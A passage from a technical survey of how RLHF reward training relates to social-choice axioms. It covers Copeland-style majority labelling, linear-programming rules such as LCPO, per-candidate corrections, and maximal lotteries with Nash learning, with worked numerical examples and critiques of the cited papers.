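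where the sum runs over all candidates, including $a$ itself. The left side increases with $r(a)$, so a candidate with more wins has a higher reward at every strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rewards are 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C.

In the thirteen-voter profile, majority cycles link all five candidates, so the fit is finite even without a penalty. The fitted rewards are 0.91 for A, 0 for B, C and D, and −0.91 for E. This is the Copeland order, whereas Soft Copeland put E first. E loses three contests by a single vote each. If one of the voters who rank D, B, C, E, A moved E to the top, E would win all four of its contests and go from last place to first. Majority labelling keeps this jump out of the training loss, but the trained model is still as sensitive to a single vote as the Copeland rule is.

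### One labeller per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this method Copeland RLHF. They assume complete rankings from all voters, free rewards and no tied contests. They then prove that the fit satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and that it ranks any Condorcet winner first, including any candidate that a majority ranks first. Their central lemma is the averaging argument above, and the rest follows from known properties of the Copeland rule. Pareto optimality holds for much the same reason as under the Borda rule.

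The proof of the lemma sets the slope of the loss to zero, which assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards. It has no such minimum when there is a Condorcet winner, and every guarantee in the theorem except Pareto optimality concerns such cases. The result still holds because the penalised version above covers them.

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why RLHF works well in practice although its loss violates so many axioms. They reject the explanation that developers avoid cycles by comparing only two responses per prompt, because InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine. Instead, they argue that because labelling is costly, we can assume exactly one person judges each pair of responses to a prompt. Different people may judge different pairs, and one person's choices may form a cycle. Every recorded vote share is then 0 or 1, so ordinary training already uses majority verdicts.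 Under this assumption, Xiao and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. It does not satisfy Pareto optimality, because when the labels on three responses form a cycle, all three get the same reward even though the recorded vote on each pair is unanimous.

This explanation has a weakness, which is that each majority is a single person's vote. Suppose one voter, drawn independently and at random from the five in the small profile, labels each pair of responses. A wins both of its recorded contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, B wins both of its contests with probability 0.4, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. The theorem's guarantee applies to whichever response wins its recorded contests, and B does so more often than A, the population's Condorcet winner.

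The argument is also untested. Xiao and colleagues describe their study as primarily theoretical, and its main text has no experiment linking RLHF's success to these axioms. They call the consistency of ordinary training largely incidental, and warn that developers who start collecting several labels per pair would lose it unless they take the majority vote before training.

### How many votes a verdict needs

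A reward model learns from many prompts, so it also averages over similar conflicts. Suppose the disagreement between A, B and C recurs across thousands of prompts, each pair gets its own random panel of voters, and the model gives each type of response the same score on every prompt. The trained model then ranks the types by their expected verdicts. The table, calculated for this report, shows the expected verdicts for several panel sizes.

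| Votes per pair | Chance that the verdict favours A over B | A's average verdict | B's average verdict | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 | B |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 | A |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.51 | A |

One vote per pair gives the Borda order, and very large panels give the Copeland order. Five votes per pair are enough to get the Copeland order here, although the majority verdict on A against B is still wrong almost a third of the time. These errors matter less when the model can average over many panels. Making each verdict reliable by itself takes dozens of votes when voters split 60–40, and thousands when they are nearly tied.

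Panels of five still cost five times as much per pair as a single labeller. A developer with a fixed budget would have to train on a fifth as many pairs, and the reward model would probably generalise less well to new responses. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many more labellers and more data.

### Linear rewards keep one guarantee and lose the other

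Ge and colleagues had already studied majority verdicts with linear rewards, where the Copeland order may not be available. Their Theorem 3.6 shows that pairwise majority consistency still holds. It covers every loss that never rises as the margin grows and that some margin brings below its value at 0. The loss need not be convex. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the proof goes as follows:

1. If some weights express the majority ranking, multiplying them by a large number widens every margin, so the total loss gets as close to zero as we like.
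2. Any other ranking gets at least one verdict wrong, which costs at least 0.69.
3. Only the majority ranking can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss.

With individual votes, the first step fails wherever voters disagree.

The proof requires weights that can grow without limit, so the penalty that was harmless for free rewards can break the guarantee for linear ones. Hollender and Kraiczy's one-voter example, in which the weight vector must have length 1, shows this, since a single voter's ranking is also the majority verdict. In the six-candidate profile where the ordinary loss violates Pareto optimality, training on verdicts still puts $c$ above $c'$ until the weight vector is longer than about 6, whereas the fit to individual votes had a length of only 0.26. Weight decay or early stopping could easily keep the weights too short to reverse that order.

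If only the direction of each majority is kept, no rule for linear rewards can guarantee Pareto optimality (Ge and colleagues, Theorem 3.7). The theorem applies to every procedure that uses only those directions, whatever its loss and whether or not it involves training.

The proof uses a candidate, $c^*$, that majorities prefer to all others but that no linear reward can rank first. Eight of the nine candidates sit at distance 1 from the origin, one in each direction along each of four features, and $c^*$ has the value 1/5 on all four. For any weights, the reward of $c^*$ is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the outer candidates has a reward equal to that absolute weight, so it ranks above $c^*$.

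Each of five voters ranks one of the four positive outer candidates first and $c^*$ second. As long as no outer candidate tops more than two ballots, $c^*$ beats each of them by majority. An outer candidate that tops no ballot is below $c^*$ on every ballot. For each outer candidate, Ge and colleagues give a set of ballots on which it never comes first, and all these sets produce the same majority directions. So whichever candidate the rule places above $c^*$, the voters may unanimously prefer $c^*$ to it, and whether they do cannot be determined from the majority directions. The construction needs four positive candidates because if there were only three and one topped no ballot, the other two would share five first places, so one of them would have a majority and beat $c^*$.

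This does not contradict the theorem of Xiao and colleagues, because free rewards can rank $c^*$ first. With linear rewards, the developer cannot respect unanimous majorities without knowing which ones they are.

### Changing which pairs the model sees

Hollender and Kraiczy change the comparisons rather than the votes. They describe each comparison by the difference between the feature vectors of its two responses. For voters with linear rewards, the direction of this difference determines which response each voter prefers, and its length affects only how strongly the comparison influences the fit. Their version of Pareto optimality covers every direction, so it also applies to pairs that are missing from the data.

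They prove that the fitted linear reward is Pareto optimal if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length. Their Theorem 4 also requires at least two voters with different directions of preference, and a loss that is convex, differentiable, bounded below, never increasing in the margin and still decreasing at 0. On such data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and the angle between it and the voter's weight vector. If the fitted reward contradicted a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards that preference would bring them closer to every voter's weights and lower every voter's loss, so the fit could not have minimized the loss.

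For the Bradley-Terry loss, an original derivation gives the fitted direction exactly. The loss can be written as

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) = \log\left(e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}\right) - \frac{m}{2}.$$

The first part is the same whichever response the voter prefers. Averaged over all directions, it depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector. The second part is linear in the weights and is lowest when they point towards the average of the voters' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. The fit therefore points in the direction

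$$\sum_i p_i \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

where a fraction $p_i$ of the voters has the weights $v_i$. If every voter gives a direction a positive score, so does their average, which is Pareto optimality.

In the six-candidate profile, 60% of the voters have weights (1, 1) and 40% have (−1, 0). The formula gives about (0.02, 0.42), so the second feature, which no voter weights negatively, gets about 17 times the weight of the first. This fit correctly ranks $c'$ above $c$, unlike the fit to the six candidates themselves.

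Because of this averaging, a majority can still lose. Suppose 60% of the voters care only about the first feature and 40% only about the second. The fit then points towards (0.6, 0.4). If one response is 1 better than another on the first feature and 2 worse on the second, the fit scores it lower, even though 60% of the voters prefer it. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency fails even on this ideal data, but they question whether it is desirable there. A consistent rule would have to follow the first group completely at 51% and ignore it completely at 49%, and in many applications a compromise may be better.

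Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference vector before they compute the loss. Rescaling alone doesn't suffice, nor does uniform coverage of directions if lengths vary with direction, as a counterexample with two weighted voters shows. Uniform coverage is harder to achieve because language-model features often have hundreds of dimensions, and there may be no pair of sensible responses that differ in a given direction. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting more where coverage is thin, but leave open how many a developer would need.

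Reweighting can also make the Bradley-Terry loss robust to clones (near copies of a response), a result Hollender and Kraiczy credit to Procaccia and colleagues (2025). In the earlier example, four wordings of A were enough to make A win the ordinary fit instead of B. If each wording of A has a weight of one quarter, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, A has the same total influence as it would with one wording, and B wins again.

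This removes the effect of duplicates but keeps the Borda order, so it doesn't make the ranking follow majority preferences. Majority verdicts keep a Condorcet winner ahead of every different response however often the developer samples its rivals, but duplicates can still decide the result when there is no Condorcet winner. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a second copy of B gives A an extra win and breaks the tie in A's favour.

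### What a verdict leaves out

A 51% majority and a unanimous vote produce the same label. In the five-voter profile, the penalised fit with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives A over B the same margin as B over C, although the voters split 3 to 2 on the first pair and all agree on the second. When reinforcement learning is then run with $\beta = 0.1$, this margin of 1.76 multiplies the starting model's odds of A against B by about 44 million, while the Bradley-Terry margin for an isolated 3-to-2 vote would multiply them by 58.

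Xiao and colleagues are uneasy about discarding the minority, and argue that if 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a fair model might give it 60% of the time. When preferences are more complicated, they propose dividing the voters into groups that each follow a Bradley-Terry model and averaging the groups' ideal response probabilities, weighted by group size. For the five voters, the model would then give response A 60% of the time and B 40%. They show that ordinary RLHF does not generally reach this target, and suggest approximating the target by the share of voters who rank each response first.

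They also claim, incorrectly, that every valid division into groups gives the same answer. Suppose one voter ranks the responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. As a single group, they split evenly on every pair, so each response gets a third. As two groups, they give A and C half each and B nothing.

Developers can give larger majorities more weight without giving up pairwise majority consistency. The proof of Theorem 3.6 holds for any positive weights on the verdicts, because the majority ranking can still bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero and every other ranking still incurs a loss for an error. The weights would change the result when the verdicts form a cycle, or when training limits the size of the rewards.

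Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) propose RGPO in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They object that existing methods treat a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote. RGPO takes several annotators' judgements on each comparison, including ties, and alternates between estimating which response is really better and estimating how reliable each annotator is. It then trains with DPO on the estimated labels, dropping estimated ties and giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. The weight always lies between one half and 1, so a unanimous comparison never counts more than twice as much as a closely divided one.

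Huang and colleagues report that RGPO outperforms standard baselines on alignment benchmarks, but it does not guarantee that the majority prevails. Its estimates assume that each comparison has a true answer, even though Huang and colleagues say they do not mean to impose a single objectively correct one. An annotator who consistently holds a minority view therefore tends to look unreliable and loses influence.

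## Enforcing the axioms as constraints in a linear program

Training a linear reward on majority verdicts can preserve the majority ranking, but it cannot guarantee that the reward respects unanimous preferences. Another approach is to write the required preferences as constraints, for example that $a$ must score at least 1 more than $b$. For a linear reward, each constraint is a linear inequality in the weights. The developer can then find the weights by linear programming, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The votes only determine which constraints go into the program, so the jumps in the voting rule don't interfere with the optimisation.

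### Filling the ranking from the top

Ge and colleagues designed a rule of this kind, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO). It fills the ranking from first place to last:

1. Take the unplaced candidate with the highest Copeland score.
2. Test whether some linear reward can rank it next while leaving the filled places unchanged and keeping every unanimous pair in order.
3. If so, give it the place. If not, test the candidate with the next-highest score.

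Each test is a linear program that looks for weights $w$ with

$$w \cdot (x_a - x_b) \ge 1$$

for every pair in which $a$ must rank above $b$, where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the feature vectors. The 1 only rules out ties, because any weights that order the pairs correctly can be scaled up until every difference is at least 1.

An example from Ge and colleagues has seven candidates with three features. P1, P2 and P3 have the value 1 on one feature each and 0 on the others. N1, N2 and N3 have −1 instead of 1. M has ¼ on all three. The three voters rank them as follows:

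- P1, M, P2, P3, N3, N2, N1
- P2, M, P1, P3, N3, N1, N2
- P3, M, P1, P2, N2, N1, N3

The majorities form the ranking M, P1, P2, P3, N3, N2, N1. But no linear reward can put M first, because one of the P or N candidates always scores higher, as with $c^*$ in the proof about majority-only rules.

Running LCPO on this profile (an original calculation) gives a ranking that differs from the majority's only in placing P1 above M. M fails the test for first place and P1 passes it. M then passes the test for second place, and the other five follow in majority order. The weights (1, 0.2, 0.1) produce this ranking, with rewards of 1 for P1, 0.325 for M and 0.2 for P2.

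### What LCPO guarantees

Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies four axioms:

- Pareto optimality holds because every test includes the unanimous pairs.
- Pairwise majority consistency holds because a majority ranking is also the Copeland order, so if a linear reward can express it, every candidate passes its test in turn.
- Majority consistency requires a candidate that a majority ranks first to come first. Such a candidate has the highest Copeland score, and it passes the test because at least one voter's own ranking puts it first.
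- Winner monotonicity requires the winner to stay first if a voter moves it up. Moving it up can only raise its Copeland score and add unanimous pairs in its favour.

The list omits Condorcet consistency because no rule restricted to linear rewards can guarantee it. In the seven-candidate example, M is the Condorcet winner, but no linear reward ranks it first.

LCPO also lacks a property that Ge and colleagues call separability. If a separable rule produces the same ranking for two groups of voters, it also produces that ranking for the combined electorate. In their counterexample, LCPO ranks $a$ first and $b$ second for a group of five voters and for a group of three, but ranks $b$ first for all eight. A linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the expressible ranking with the fewest disagreements, is separable but violates Pareto optimality. Restricting it to rankings that respect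 unanimous pairwise preferences restores Pareto optimality but loses separability.

With $m$ candidates, LCPO needs up to $m(m+1)/2$ linear programs. That is 28 for the seven candidates above and about two million for 2,000.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares LCPO with the Bradley-Terry fit in a simulation on the six-candidate profile, where the fit reverses the unanimous preference for $c'$ over $c$. With 2,000 sampled comparisons per pair, the Bradley-Terry fit violated both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency in all 30 runs, and LCPO violated neither. With only 100 comparisons per pair, LCPO still returned the majority ranking in every run. Even with five, it ranked $c'$ above $c$, but only because the rule enforces that pair directly, since five votes cannot establish that the whole population agrees. Both methods ranked the same candidate first,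 so enforcing the axioms did not change the top response.

### What LCPO assumes

LCPO requires at least one linear reward that respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues ensure that one exists by assuming that each voter's ranking comes from a linear reward on the same features. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) explains that, for language models, this means assuming that text embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text) are rich enough to express people's preferences as linear functions.

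The assumption fails, for example, when three responses differ only in length and everyone prefers the middle one, because no linear reward can rank that response first. No candidate then passes the first test, and LCPO returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can check the assumption without collecting complete rankings.

When the assumption holds, part of the Pareto guarantee extends to responses that nobody has compared. Hollender and Kraiczy note that a voter with a linear reward who prefers each of two changes in the features also prefers any sum of positive multiples of them. The same is true of the weights that LCPO finds, so if they order the unanimous pairs in the data correctly, they also correctly order any new pair whose feature difference is a sum of positive multiples of the differences in those pairs.

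LCPO can still misrank other new pairs. In the six-candidate profile, the voters' weights are (1, 1) and (−1, 0), so all voters would prefer a new response with features (−0.5, 0.6) to $c$, which is at (0, 0) and so always has reward 0. LCPO's ranking of the six candidates is compatible with the weights (1, 0.6), which give the new response a reward of −0.14, and equally with (1, 1), which give it 0.1. LCPO determines a ranking of the known candidates, but the choice among the weights that produce this ranking can greatly affect how other responses are ranked.

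### A correction for every candidate

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require linear voters. They add a correction $\varepsilon_a$ to each candidate's linear reward:

$$r(a) = w \cdot x_a + \varepsilon_a .$$

With free corrections, this reward can express any ranking. In the length example, a small positive correction puts the middle response first. The method looks for the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms:

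$$\min_{w,\,\varepsilon} \; \sum_a |\varepsilon_a| \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (x_a - x_b) + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \ge \eta$$

for every pair on which a majority prefers $a$ to $b$. Unanimous pairs are among these. The number $\eta$ is the smallest allowed margin, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards. This is a single linear program, since standard techniques turn the absolute values into linear constraints.

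If the majority preferences form a cycle, no reward can satisfy all the constraints. Nasipuri and colleagues first considered dropping every majority constraint when this happens and keeping only the unanimous pairs. But then a cycle among three losing candidates would also remove the majority constraints that rank a Condorcet winner first. Their method instead sorts the candidates by their number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drops only the majority preferences that contradict this order. It drops at most five times as many preferences as necessary.

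A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it comes first and keeps all its constraints. The constraints for unanimous pairs also remain, because the candidate everyone prefers always has fewer defeats than the other.

The corrected reward therefore satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency, whatever the features and whether or not the voters are linear. This guarantee is less impressive than it sounds, because setting all the weights to zero and choosing corrections that rank the candidates in Copeland order would satisfy the same axioms. The program is useful because it minimises the corrections, and their minimum size measures how far the votes are from anything a linear reward can express.

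On the seven-candidate profile with $\eta = 0.1$, an original calculation gives the following solution. Only M needs a correction.

| Candidate | Linear part | Correction | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.1125 | 0.2375 | 0.35 |
| P1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| P2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| P3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| N3 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| N2 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| N1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The corrected rewards give the full majority ranking, with M first. Without its correction, M drops to third, behind P1 and P2. The linear part alone ranks two pairs against the majority, while LCPO's linear reward does so for only one, so small corrections do not always mean few wrong pairs.

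### Counting wrong pairs, and the return of the hinge loss

The linear part matters because a developer can only use the corrections for responses that were in the data. A new response has features but no correction. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second goal, which is that the linear part should get as few pairs wrong as possible. For each retained pair they introduce a variable $u_{ab}$ that can be only 0 or 1, and minimise

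$$\sum_a |\varepsilon_a| + \lambda \sum_{(a,b)} u_{ab} \quad \text{with} \quad L\, u_{ab} \ge \eta - w \cdot (x_a - x_b),$$

where $L$ is a large constant. If the linear part's margin on a pair is below $\eta$, the right side is positive and $u_{ab}$ has to be 1. The second sum therefore counts the pairs that fall short. When $\lambda$ is large enough, the program minimises this count first and the corrections second.

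Because of the 0-or-1 variables, this is an integer program, and the underlying problem of minimising misordered pairs is NP-hard. Nasipuri and colleagues relax the program by allowing $u_{ab}$ to be any number from 0 upwards, and remove $L$. The program makes each variable as small as its constraint permits, so at the minimum

$$u_{ab} = \max\big(0,\; \eta - w \cdot (x_a - x_b)\big).$$

This is the hinge loss, with its kink at a margin of $\eta$. The relaxed program therefore minimises the total correction plus $\lambda$ times the hinge loss on majority verdicts. At large $\lambda$, this amounts to training a linear reward on majority verdicts with a convex surrogate and capped weights. The different solver does not remove the surrogate's tendency to give more weight to responses that are far apart.

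Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate the method with an example that shows this tendency. One voter ranks four candidates described by a single feature, with values from best to worst of −1, −2, 60 and −3. With $\eta = 1$, a weight of about −0.016 minimizes the total correction but reverses four of the six pairs, while a positive weight would reverse only two. Nasipuri and colleagues report that the relaxed program with $\lambda = 30$ finds the positive weight, but recalculating from the program's definition gives a different result.

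| Weight | Pairs reversed | Total correction | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0161 | 4 | 3.03 | 5.10 |
| 0.0159 | 2 | 4.95 | 6.89 |

The negative weight has both the smaller correction and the smaller hinge loss, so it is the relaxed program's solution for every $\lambda$. The positive weight reverses two pairs, both involving the distant candidate at 60, and each adds almost 2 to its hinge loss. Three pairs that it orders correctly also add almost 1 each, because their margins are far below $\eta$. An exact count would not penalize distant candidates more. On the seven-candidate profile, the relaxed program also returns the weights in the table above for every $\lambda$, so M stays third.

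### What the linear part can guarantee

The linear part inherits the axioms when it needs no corrections. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that it needs none exactly when some linear reward within the weight limits separates every retained pair by at least $\eta$. If $\eta$ is too large, corrections can be non-zero even when a linear reward could reproduce the ranking.

They also give a test that doesn't depend on $\eta$. A linear reward can order all the retained pairs correctly unless some combination of the differences $x_a - x_b$, with non-negative coefficients that are not all zero, sums to zero. In the length example, the middle response differs from the shortest by +1 and from the longest by −1. These differences sum to zero, so no linear reward can prefer the middle response to both.

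When corrections are needed, the linear part has no guarantee. Both programs use only the directions of the majorities, so the impossibility theorem of Ge and colleagues for majority-only rules applies to the linear part. On some profile, it must contradict a unanimous preference, even when every voter is linear. The theorem does not apply to LCPO, which treats unanimous pairs separately. The relaxed program could also avoid the problem by requiring the linear part to order unanimous pairs as the voters do, as long as some linear reward can order them all that way.

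Nasipuri and colleagues also show that, for the program without the hinge term, the total correction is at most $\eta \lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$ for $m$ candidates, and that some profiles require at least half that much. They note that the bound stays constant as $m$ grows if $\eta$ shrinks like $1/m^2$. However, shrinking $\eta$ mostly just rescales the corrections. With all weights at zero, halving $\eta$ halves the corrections and leaves the ranking unchanged.

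### Synthetic rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues compared both linear programs with a linear Bradley-Terry fit, always scoring only the linear part. In the main synthetic test, 11 voters ranked 50 candidates, each with 25 random features. The rankings came from a Mallows model, which scatters rankings at random around a reference ranking. In this test, a linear reward produced the reference ranking. A dispersion parameter between 0 and 1 controls the scatter. Every voter reports the reference ranking at 0, and all rankings are equally likely at 1.

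The relaxed program had the fewest violations across this range, and the Bradley-Terry fit had many more. The gap widened as the rankings became more scattered. But when the rankings are very scattered, the majorities are mostly chance, so agreeing with more of them shows only that a method can fit noise. With six candidates and five features, neither linear program made any errors, because a linear reward can then express every ranking.

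A separate test with 25 candidates varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 200. The total hinge loss fell steadily. The number of wrongly ordered pairs also tended to fall, but not at every step, as expected if the program minimises a surrogate for that number.

### The Habermas Machine data

In the test on human rankings, which used the Habermas Machine data, the Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs. Each trial combined 500 elections, with 2,000 statements in total and 768 features per statement. The second column below gives the results of the program that only minimises corrections.

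| | Corrections only | Relaxed program | Linear Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retained pairs reversed | 1.59% | 1.39% | 17.51% |
| Unanimous pairs reversed | 0.65% | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| Other majority pairs reversed | 1.91% | 1.72% | 22.71% |
| Running time in seconds | 309 | 722 | 2,979 |

The paper describes the improvement over Bradley-Terry as a 16.12% reduction, but the drop from 17.51% to 1.39% is 16.12 percentage points, or 92% in relative terms. The hinge term itself contributed little, lowering total violations by 0.2 points, while results varied by about a point between trials.

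All of these figures come from the pairs that the methods were fitted to. Nasipuri and colleagues report no test on held-out comparisons, although they chose the linear part because it can score unseen responses. The gap is serious because 500 rankings of four statements contain only 1,500 independent reward differences, about two for each of the 768 weights. A linear reward with that much freedom can fit many of the rankings without learning anything that applies to new statements.

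Their additional results with fewer features make this concern more pressing. They repeated the 500-election test after compressing the features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

| Features | All pairs reversed: relaxed program | All pairs reversed: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed: relaxed program | Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley-Terry |
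|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 200 | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | 6.70% |
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |

The advantage over Bradley-Terry shrinks from 16 points to about 2 as the number of features falls. With 500 features or fewer, Bradley-Terry reverses fewer unanimous pairs than the relaxed program does. This is probably because Bradley-Terry counts individual votes, so a 5-to-0 pair affects the weights more than a 3-to-2 pair, while the relaxed program treats them alike. Real preference datasets usually have far more comparisons than a linear reward has weights, so the lower rows probably better reflect practice.

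The methods also differ in several ways that the comparison doesn't separate. The linear programs used majority verdicts and the Bradley-Terry fit used individual votes, so part of the gap may come from the labels. Fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to majority verdicts would have isolated the effect of the labels, but the paper doesn't include that baseline. The Bradley-Terry weights also had to lie between −1 and 1. This limit hardly constrains a program that needs margins of only 0.00001, but it can distort a fit whose loss keeps falling as margins grow. The Bradley-Terry fit used a general-purpose optimiser that stopped after at most 100 iterations, so its running time is weak evidence of how fast ordinary gradient descent would be.

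## Letting the outcome be random: maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Majority labels and linear programs still give each response a single reward, and no set of rewards can agree with a majority cycle. But a language model samples its words at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time and doesn't need a single best response. The developer can therefore look for a lottery, which gives each response a probability. These probabilities can change gradually, so gradient descent can adjust them.

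### A game between two lotteries

Imagine two players who each choose a lottery, $p$ and $q$. Each player draws a response, the voters compare the two, and the first player receives the net votes. The expected pay-off is

$$V(p,q) = \sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,N(a,b),$$

where $N(a,b)$ is the net votes of $a$ against $b$. If $q$ stays fixed, this is linear in $p$, and its slope for $p(a)$ is the expected net votes of $a$ against $q$. The pay-off is also linear in the vote shares, so a single vote on each sampled pair gives an unbiased estimate of it. Single votes cannot do this for the Copeland score.

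A maximal lottery is a lottery $p$ with $V(p,q) \ge 0$ for every $q$, so no other lottery beats it in expected net votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) traces the idea to Kreweras and Fishburn. A maximal lottery always exists because the game is zero-sum and symmetric, so neither player has an advantage when both play optimally. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time, whereas finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard.

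### A cycle with unequal majorities

Suppose eleven voters rank three candidates as follows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 1 net vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 5. The maximal lottery gives A probability 1/3, B 5/9 and C 1/9. Checking this lottery against each single candidate is enough to confirm that it is maximal, because the pay-off is linear.

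| Opponent | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C | Expected net votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5/9 × (−1) = −5/9 | 1/9 × 5 = 5/9 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 × (−3) = −1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 × (−5) = −5/3 | 5/9 × 3 = 5/3 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with all three candidates, so nothing beats it. In a cycle of three, each candidate's probability is proportional to the net votes in the contest between the other two. C gets little probability because A's lead over B is small, even though C has the largest victory and ties with B for the highest Borda score.

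With this pattern, a voter can lower an option's probability by ranking it higher. Suppose the voter who ranks C, B, A moves A above B. A's lead over B grows from 1 to 3, and the lottery becomes 3/11 for A, 5/11 for B and 3/11 for C, so A's probability drops from 33% to 27%. The stronger A is against B, the more weight the lottery has to put on C, which beats A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this violation of monotonicity, which the Borda rule avoids, among the weaknesses of maximal lotteries.

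### What the lottery guarantees

If there is a Condorcet winner $c$, the maximal lottery always picks it. Putting all the weight on $c$ is maximal because $c$ beats every rival. Any other lottery gives some weight to candidates that lose to $c$, so it has negative expected net votes against $c$ and is not maximal. In the five-voter profile, where three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the lottery always returns A. It does not rank B against C, so pairwise majority consistency, which concerns whole rankings, does not apply to it.

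The lottery also respects unanimous preferences, for much the same reason as the Borda rule. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, moving all of $b$'s weight to $a$ produces a lottery that beats the old one, so a maximal lottery gives $b$ no weight. Khalaf and colleagues note that copies of a candidate with identical margins only split that candidate's probability. Adding a second copy of B to a cycle can change the Copeland winner, but in the maximal lottery here, the two copies would share B's 5/9.

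Even with a random outcome, a small change in the votes can make the result jump. Kim and colleagues point out that with two candidates, the lottery flips from one to the other when the vote share passes one half. Any rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner all the probability must do this. In the eleven-voter cycle, B's probability approaches 5/8 as A's lead over B shrinks to almost nothing. Once B takes the lead, B is the Condorcet winner and its probability jumps to 1. For any given set of votes, though, the training objective is now smooth.

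### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains language models on this game. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Instead of a reward model, the developer fits a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first, so it can represent cycles. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that do as well as possible against those of the best opposing language model.

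Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the solution of this game is a maximal lottery. If $w(a,b)$ is the vote share of $a$ against $b$ and there are $n$ voters, then

$$\frac{N(a,b)}{n} = 2\,w(a,b) - 1.$$

Payoffs measured in vote shares and in net votes therefore differ only by a constant factor and an added constant, so the best strategy is the same for both. The proof also holds with indifferent voters if each counts as half a vote for each side. If indifferent voters choose at random when asked, the recorded comparisons already count them this way on average. The theorem concerns the exact solution and does not show that a training algorithm finds it.

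For training, Maura-Rivero and colleagues use an existing self-play algorithm, SPO. It needs only one language model, because both players in the game have the same options:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current model.
2. Reward each response with its average predicted vote share against the other samples.
3. Update the model by reinforcement learning, and repeat.
4. At the end, return an equal mixture of the models from all rounds.

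The rewards change from round to round because they depend on the model's current outputs. They also take more computation, because $k$ samples give $k(k-1)/2$ pairs to judge, whereas a reward model scores each sample once.

### Why the average matters

A short argument shows why the fourth step is essential. Let $p_t$ be the model's lottery in round $t$. The model always earns 0 on average against itself. Suppose the algorithm learns well enough that, for every fixed response $b$, the average pay-off $V(b, p_t)$ over the rounds is at most a small $\varepsilon$. Since $V$ is linear, this average equals the pay-off of $b$ against the average lottery, so no response beats the average lottery by more than $\varepsilon$.

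The latest model has no such guarantee. When B is common in the cycle, A earns more and its probability rises. A's success then favours C, and C's success favours B again. Take a standard update that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta V(a,p_t)}$ and rescales, where $\eta$ is the step size. Let $p^*$ be the maximal lottery, and measure the distance to it by $D_t = \sum_a p^*(a) \log \frac{p^*(a)}{p_t(a)}$. An original calculation gives

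$$D_{t+1} - D_t = \log \sum_a p_t(a)\, e^{\eta V(a,p_t)} \;-\; \eta\, V(p^*, p_t).$$

The last term is zero because $p^*$ ties with every candidate. The exponents in the sum average to zero, so the sum is at least 1, because the exponential function is convex. So the distance never shrinks, and it grows at every step unless training starts at the lottery. With small steps, the model circles the maximal lottery and slowly drifts outwards, while the average of all rounds approaches it.

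Saving every round takes little storage for three candidates but a lot for a language model with billions of parameters. Brodkey and colleagues, whose algorithm for overlapping groups also returns an average, note that a developer can pick one saved round at random for each response. This still requires storing every round. The averaging argument also requires the pay-off to be linear in what the algorithm adjusts. Like the convergence proof for worst-off-group objectives, it therefore does not apply when the algorithm adjusts a network's parameters.

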